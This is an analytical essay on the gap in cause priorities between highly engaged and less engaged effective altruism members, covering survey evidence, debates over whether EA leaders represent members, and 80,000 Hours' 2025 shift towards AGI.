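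He also guessed that support from EA elites had shifted opinion partly through means other than funding. Organisations such as Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Global conferences, could influence members by advocating for particular causes even if they had less money.

Some survey evidence fits this explanation. Moss reported that in 2020, respondents named 80,000 Hours far more often than any other source as having helped them change their mind or learn something important about how to have an impact. Highly engaged respondents were more likely to credit 80,000 Hours' website and one-to-one advice with a large positive influence, while less engaged respondents were more likely to credit GiveWell.

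People who had come to EA through 80,000 Hours had 1.9 times the odds of prioritising AI risk in 2019. Those who came through The Life You Can Save, which promotes giving to fight global poverty, had 2.3 times the odds of rating poverty higher. But people choose which organisations to follow, so these figures partly reflect what they already cared about.

Others may go along with the community without being convinced of longtermism. One commenter on Todd's post felt "pretty agnostic" about it but had put the community's preferences first, and so might have looked like a convert. The same person suspected that some members felt they had to appear longtermist to keep their access to the community. Moss has also written that much of the community historically deferred to its central organisations.

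Nobody has measured how common this kind of deference is. In 2022, highly engaged respondents were less likely to agree that EA should defer to mainstream experts on most topics. But that question does not cover deference within EA, and someone who ignores mainstream experts may still follow 80,000 Hours' advice.

### Traits and attitudes people bring with them

The engagement gap remains after adjusting for gender, age and race, so it is not explained only by which demographic groups become highly engaged. Ballan describes the effects of these traits in 2024 as small by comparison. Men and younger people lean more towards longtermist causes, and white respondents leaned slightly further towards them in 2022. The commenter huw speculated that people who are more distant from suffering find it easier to favour these causes.

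Attitudes to risk are a more promising explanation. Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey* that highly engaged people were more comfortable with low-probability, high-impact interventions. They were also more willing to be roughly risk-neutral, that is, to judge a gamble by its average payoff even if it will probably achieve nothing. These associations held after adjusting for demographics. People with these attitudes tended to rate AI risk higher as a cause, and global poverty and climate change lower.

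The attitudes were much less closely associated with support for biosecurity and nuclear security. This resembles the 2024 engagement gap over longtermist causes, which was mostly about AI. However, comfort with long shots does not easily explain why highly engaged people also give animal welfare higher priority. Beliefs about whether ants can feel pain were the beliefs most reliably associated with support for animal welfare.

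It is also unclear whether these attitudes came before engagement. A newcomer might learn to think in terms of expected payoffs at an EA reading group, and comfort with risk would then be a result of engagement. Elsey and Moss modelled attitudes and priorities separately, so their results do not show how much of the gap would remain among people with the same attitude to risk.

Some evidence suggests that existing priorities affect who joins. In the 2023–24 supplementary survey, 57.2% of respondents thought they would at least probably have become involved even if the community had not been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time, but 31.5% thought it more likely that they would not have. If a poor match keeps people from joining, it could also keep them from becoming more involved later, though the question did not cover that.

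### How persuasion and departure can look the same

In a hypothetical group of 100 new members, 50 quickly become highly engaged and 50 do not. In each half, 15 people favour longtermist causes and 35 favour neartermist ones. Both halves are 30% longtermist, so there is no gap between them.

Now suppose that one of two things happens to the highly engaged group, while the less engaged group stays the same:

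| | Persuasion alone | Departure alone |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | 10 neartermists become longtermists | 20 neartermists leave EA |
| Highly engaged members afterwards | 25 longtermist, 25 neartermist | 15 longtermist, 15 neartermist |
| Longtermist share, highly engaged | 50% | 50% |
| Longtermist share, less engaged | 30% | 30% |
| Gap | 20 points | 20 points |

A survey taken at the end would find the same gap in both cases. The highly engaged group is smaller after the departures, but in practice this would be hard to interpret because new members keep arriving and nobody knows exactly how many people don't respond.

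The kind of withdrawal Denise described would have a larger effect. If the same 20 neartermists stayed in EA but became less engaged, the highly engaged group would still be 50% longtermist. In the less engaged group, 15 of 70 people (21%) would be longtermists, so the gap would widen to 29 points.

Following the same 100 people over time would distinguish these cases. With persuasion, all 100 would still respond, but 10 would have changed their priorities. With departure, 20 people who were neartermists in the first survey would be missing, and the rest would have the same priorities as before. With withdrawal, 20 people's engagement ratings would have fallen, but nobody's priorities would have changed.

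Several of these things could happen at once. Moss has suggested estimating how many neartermists should have converted, then checking whether fewer remain than expected. If 10 of the 35 highly engaged neartermists were expected to convert, 25 should remain. Finding only 15 would suggest that another 10 had left or withdrawn.

Rethink Priorities has matched some individuals across surveys, but the people it could match between late 2022 and late 2023 were more satisfied with the community than other respondents. A study that followed only people who kept answering would therefore tend to miss the dissatisfied members who matter most for testing whether departures from EA explain the pattern. Researchers would also need to contact people who had stopped responding and ask whether they had left EA or just stopped taking the survey.

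## How the gap was used in arguments about who represents the community

Before the survey had an engagement scale, people were already arguing about whether EA's organisations reflect its members. In *Problems with EA representativeness and how to solve it* (2018), Joey Savoie, who helps people start new charities, argued that material presenting EA to the public should be representative, meaning that it should match what "a suitably broad selection of EAs truly think". Someone who sincerely believes that Fair Trade is the best cause would still mislead newcomers by telling them that EA is all about Fair Trade.

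One of his main examples was EA Global. By his count, the 2018 talks included 11.5 hours on existential risk, 4.5 on animal welfare and 3 on global poverty, so existential risk took 61% of the hours spent on these three causes. The conference's curator replied that 25% of talks were about AI and other catastrophic risks, 21% about animals, 14% about global health, and the rest about other subjects. By that count, catastrophic risks still came first among the three causes, but with 42% of the talks.

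Savoie also warned that a lopsided conference can come to look representative, because people who care about poverty stop going and a later survey of attendees then finds that most favour existential risk. He preferred to sample the community through the EA Survey or the EA Forum. Some people objected that experienced members know more, and he suggested looking separately at those with five or more years of involvement, or at staff of organisations that most of the community recognises as EA. His strictest proposal was that anything presented as representing EA should give at least 20% of its space to each of existential risk, animals and poverty.

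The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) responded that August with *CEA on community building, representativeness, and the EA Summit* (2018), in which Vaughan and Hesketh-Rowe distinguished descriptive work, which reflects what members are doing and thinking, from prescriptive work, which follows CEA's own view of what will do the most good. They thought resources for the whole community, including EA Global, should lean towards the descriptive.

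But they were unsure whom CEA should represent. If it followed everyone who identifies with EA, it might have to work on issues that experts consider unimportant. If it followed community leaders, it might ignore what the great majority of members care about. They expected the best answer to be a hybrid of the two but did not know how it would work.

Evidence about the priorities of EA's leaders came mainly from surveys of the Leaders Forum, an invitation-only meeting of staff from EA organisations. When 80,000 Hours published results from the 2017 meeting, one respondent doubted that the results represented even the leaders' views. The 2019 survey went to 56 people, and 33 answered. Critics complained that organisations working on global poverty were largely missing, and the organisers acknowledged that the event skewed longtermist. Max Dalton, CEA's director, said it was fairer to see the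 attendees as people CEA staff thought it useful to bring together than as a definitive list of leaders.

### Todd's argument

In May 2020, Benjamin Todd used the first results from the engagement scale to answer these critics. His organisation, 80,000 Hours, had faced the same complaint as CEA. In *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community*, he pointed out that critics often compared the leaders with the whole EA Survey sample. Anyone can take the survey, so he saw no clear reason to let its average set the community's priorities. He compared the leaders with the most engaged respondents instead, and argued in three steps:

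1. Leaders and highly engaged members have similar priorities. The average Leaders Forum attendee wanted 54% of EA's resources to go to longtermist causes, 20% to meta causes and 24% to near-term ones. Among level-5 respondents, 48% named a longtermist top cause, 28% a meta cause and 24% a near-term one.
2. These members are a much larger group than the leaders. About 450 respondents chose level 5. Todd guessed that the survey had reached 40% of engaged people, which implies about 1,000 at that level, compared with roughly 30 leaders.
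3. It is reasonable to design shared infrastructure, such as EA Global, around this core.

He concluded that the main division was between the core and people who were new or moderately engaged. Respondents at level 3 most often chose global poverty (29.8%) or climate change (19.5%) as their top cause.

The match in the first step is less informative than it looks because an ideal portfolio is different from a top cause, as Todd himself said. The same list of top causes is consistent with very different portfolios. Suppose each level-5 respondent wanted 70% of resources to go to their favourite of the three categories and 15% to each of the others. Their average portfolio would then give longtermist causes about 41% (0.48 × 70% + 0.52 × 15%), well below the leaders' 54%. If each respondent wanted all resources to go to their favourite, the figure would be 48%.

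Rethink Priorities did ask members for a portfolio in its supplementary survey of 2023–24. On average, they gave more to global health and less to AI than the leaders had in 2019. The members' survey had no separate meta category, so the fairest comparison leaves meta out. Of the remaining resources, the leaders gave 54 ÷ (54 + 24), or 69%, to longtermist causes, while the members gave about 42%. The surveys were more than four years apart, and the members' survey included less engaged people, though the results were similar among the highly engaged alone. This comparison is still better evidence on this point than Todd's, and it suggests that leaders and members were further apart than he thought.

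The size of the core also depends on where it stops. Todd wrote of "the most engaged 1,000-2,000 people", and reaching 2,000 means adding level 4. The last row of this table is an estimate, worked out from the two rows above it and the roughly equal numbers of people at levels 4 and 5:

| Group | Longtermist | Meta | Near-term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders Forum 2019 (ideal portfolio) | 54% | 20% | 24% |
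| Level 5 (top cause) | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Levels 4 and 5 (top cause) | 43% | about 24% | 33% |
| Level 4 alone (top cause, estimated) | about 38% | about 20% | about 42% |

Todd called the differences for levels 4 and 5 combined "fairly modest", but the combined figure obscures a difference between the two levels. People at level 4 seem to have leaned slightly towards near-term causes. The highly engaged group was therefore itself divided, and the priorities of the second thousand members of Todd's core were less similar to the leaders' than those of the first thousand.

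The third step is a judgement about what organisations should do, which survey data cannot settle. Two years earlier, Vaughan and Hesketh-Rowe had listed EA Global as a resource for the entire community. Designing EA Global around the core also risks the self-reinforcing pattern Savoie had described, especially since the engagement scale gives attending the conference as an example of level 4 engagement.

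### Whether agreement counts if dissenters have left

Other critics accepted Todd's figures and asked how the agreement came about. Michael Plant, a commenter on the post, thought it would be a poor result if members agreed with their leaders because those who disagreed had left. He added that if one thinks leaders should represent members, leaders who have changed members' priorities have "cause for remorse, not celebration". He suggested inviting a wider range of people to the Leaders Forum.

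Todd replied that he was not taking a stance on how important representativeness is. He wanted people to focus instead on how to design a community in which new and moderately engaged members have mainstream priorities and the core has some unusual ones. If people were leaving, he thought the cause was the unusual focus of about 2,000 highly engaged people rather than a gap between them and their leaders. He conceded in a footnote that leaders might have caused the shift, but thought future decisions should be based on the community as it is today.

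That answer is reasonable for planning next year's conference, but it does not help anyone who wants to cite members' agreement as a reason to trust the leaders. If leaders shaped core members' views, or decided who stayed in the core, the agreement is not independent support for the leaders' judgement.

Grayden, who later criticized the engagement scale, objected to the very idea of a core. Grayden complained that Todd would not count people who earn money to give it away, although EA needs people to fund its work and they are "as necessary as the other people".

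### Three standards for organisations

Much of the disagreement comes from different views on whether organisations should match the priorities of all members, match those of the most involved members, or follow the best arguments regardless of what members think.

Savoie's proposals are closest to the first standard. That standard would give global poverty a large share, since 32% of respondents in 2019 chose it when they had to pick one broad area, second to the long-term future. Todd's data are relevant to the second standard, which favours longtermist causes, though a quarter to a third of the core's support goes to near-term ones. Membership figures are largely irrelevant under the third standard. They might be weak evidence if involved people have thought harder about causes and their views do not just reflect who joined and who stayed.

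Ryan Carey defended the third standard in a debate under 80,000 Hours' *Launching a new resource* (2021). He thought a movement for finding the best causes would be in serious trouble if it started choosing them by vote. Since EA exists to help others, he argued, it should defer to reason, evidence and expertise as far as possible. An anonymous critic asked why EA should defer only to longtermist experts, and Carey replied that he had not said it should. Denise, who had also commented on Todd's post, doubted that the field was old enough to have experts in the usual sense. She argued that the gap in knowledge about choosing causes between these experts and people already heavily involved in EA was much smaller than the gap between an electrician and herself on wiring.

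### The bait-and-switch problem

Whichever standard an organisation picks, it could introduce newcomers to familiar causes first, such as global health and climate change. Todd rejected this approach. He doubted that it was better at finding people who would end up in the core, and he thought it took time away from more important causes. He also thought newcomers could feel subjected to a "bait and switch" when they discovered the core's real priorities.

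But Todd accepted that stating unusual priorities openly could put off people who might do a lot of good in other areas and people who would have come to agree with the core later. 80,000 Hours had chosen to be open about its priorities while trying to stay welcoming to people with other interests.

This choice led to an argument in April 2021, when 80,000 Hours released *Effective Altruism: An Introduction*, a selection of ten episodes from its podcast. None was dedicated to animal welfare or global development. The organisation said it had focused on its overall way of thinking. It added that the first interview covered both causes and that an opening episode directed listeners to other interviews about them. The opening episode also mentioned the 2019 survey, in which more people called global poverty a top priority than said the same of climate change or AI.

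Brian Tan, a commenter, thought a series with that title should not lean so heavily towards longtermism. Neel Nanda imagined a newcomer who listens to all ten episodes, forgets the caveats in the first, and decides that EA cares only about "weird, abstract things". Plant pointed out that 17% of EA Survey respondents had first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours, and wanted the organisation to act more like a public broadcaster. Rob Bensinger preferred a range of competing introductions, and wanted critics who thought longtermism was wrong to argue that directly instead of complaining that their group was underrepresented. Tan answered that few people could compete with 80,000 Hours' reach.

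Both sides used the engagement data. Carey wrote that highly engaged people favoured AI and other longtermist causes over global poverty by 4 to 1, much as the leaders did. Tan replied that this ratio would still justify one or two episodes out of ten on near-term causes. Both comments linked to Todd's post.

Tan had the stronger argument. Carey's ratio covers only global poverty, and Todd's figures for all near-term causes give 2 to 1 at level 5 and about 1.3 to 1 for levels 4 and 5 together. If ten episodes were divided according to the core's priorities, two or three would be about near-term causes. This test is crude, because several of the chosen episodes were about ways of thinking rather than particular causes. But Gregory Lewis, a longtermist, reached a similar conclusion. He thought the views of highly engaged people could justify a substantial slant towards longtermism, but that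 the series slanted further than those views could justify.

80,000 Hours promised a new interview with someone who favoured causes with stronger evidence or more immediate benefits, and later launched a companion series called *Effective Altruism: Ten Global Problems*. In a later episode list for its *Effective Altruism* series, the third interview is with Alexander Berger, on improving global health and wellbeing. The 80,000 Hours website also directs people to introductions that are less focused on longtermism.

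In *Should EA be explicitly long-termist or uncommitted?*, Leong (2022) described a conflict between people who welcomed the growing longtermism of highly engaged members and major organisations, and people who preferred EA's older emphasis on high standards of evidence. He mostly sided with the first group but worried that some in the second were unsure whether they still had a place in EA.

In May 2022, a post on the EA Forum argued that EA is more than longtermism, partly because global health still received the largest share of Open Philanthropy's grants. One commenter blamed "elite messaging" for making longtermism look more dominant than it was, and recalled that past surveys supported this. David Moss replied that cause preferences varied with engagement. Near-term causes were much more popular at levels 1 to 3, level 4 rated the main groups of causes about equally, and level 5 strongly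 favoured longtermist and meta causes. Even at level 5, respondents on average thought near-term causes deserved significant resources. Moss's figures for level 4 suggest that Todd's core contained two groups with rather different views.

### 80,000 Hours' shift to AI in 2025

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus much further. *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) announced that the organisation would put its new effort into helping the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. The organisation defined AGI as AI that performs as well as at least half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it thought AGI by 2030 was plausible. The version on its own website, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours, 2025), gives a looser estimate of "within the next decade".

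80,000 Hours would keep its existing articles on other causes online but did not expect to publish new ones unless they were relevant to AGI. It expected about 80% of podcast episodes to be about AI, up from roughly 40% over the previous two years. It would keep jobs in other areas on its job board but apply a stricter standard for listing them. Bowerman told one critic that the organisation's purpose was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to get people into EA.

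Oscar Howie, chief of staff to CEA's chief executive, replied that CEA would keep its "principles-first" approach, which promotes EA's ways of thinking without recommending one fixed cause. CEA thought it could contribute most by sustainably growing the number of people who put those principles into practice, and a week later it published a strategy for building the community's momentum. Howie agreed that reducing AI risk was critically important and did not criticise 80,000 Hours for changing its focus. He said CEA might need to fill some of the gaps left by the change.

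The bait-and-switch problem came up again, this time over career advice from 80,000 Hours. Noah Birnbaum, who helped run the EA group at the University of Chicago, said the group would probably stop sending participants in its introductory course to 80,000 Hours. Nick Laing thought sending people there would feel like a bait and switch if all its advice led to AI. Nanda, who in 2021 had worried about newcomers getting the wrong idea of EA, considered 80,000 Hours' new position an improvement because the organization was being open about its views.

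Neither the announcement nor the most upvoted discussions beneath it cited the survey's results by engagement. A comment by zdgroff came closest. He worked on AI full-time but thought central EA organisations should not commit to a single cause. He cited the EA Survey as showing that existential risk was not most members' top cause, and that about 30% would not have joined if EA had not focused on their top cause.

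Splitting the results by engagement would have weakened his first point only a little. Even at engagement level 5 in 2019, slightly under half of respondents had named a longtermist top cause, and highly engaged respondents in 2024 wanted well under half of EA's resources to go to longtermist causes. The data therefore offered little support for the idea that an almost exclusive focus on AI reflected what the core wanted. But 80,000 Hours did not defend its decision by appealing to the core's views. Arden Koehler, who ran its website, replied that it had long given existential risks higher priority than the community as a whole did. She accepted that its audience might shrink, but thought it could still do more good by telling people how urgent it thought the risks from AI were.
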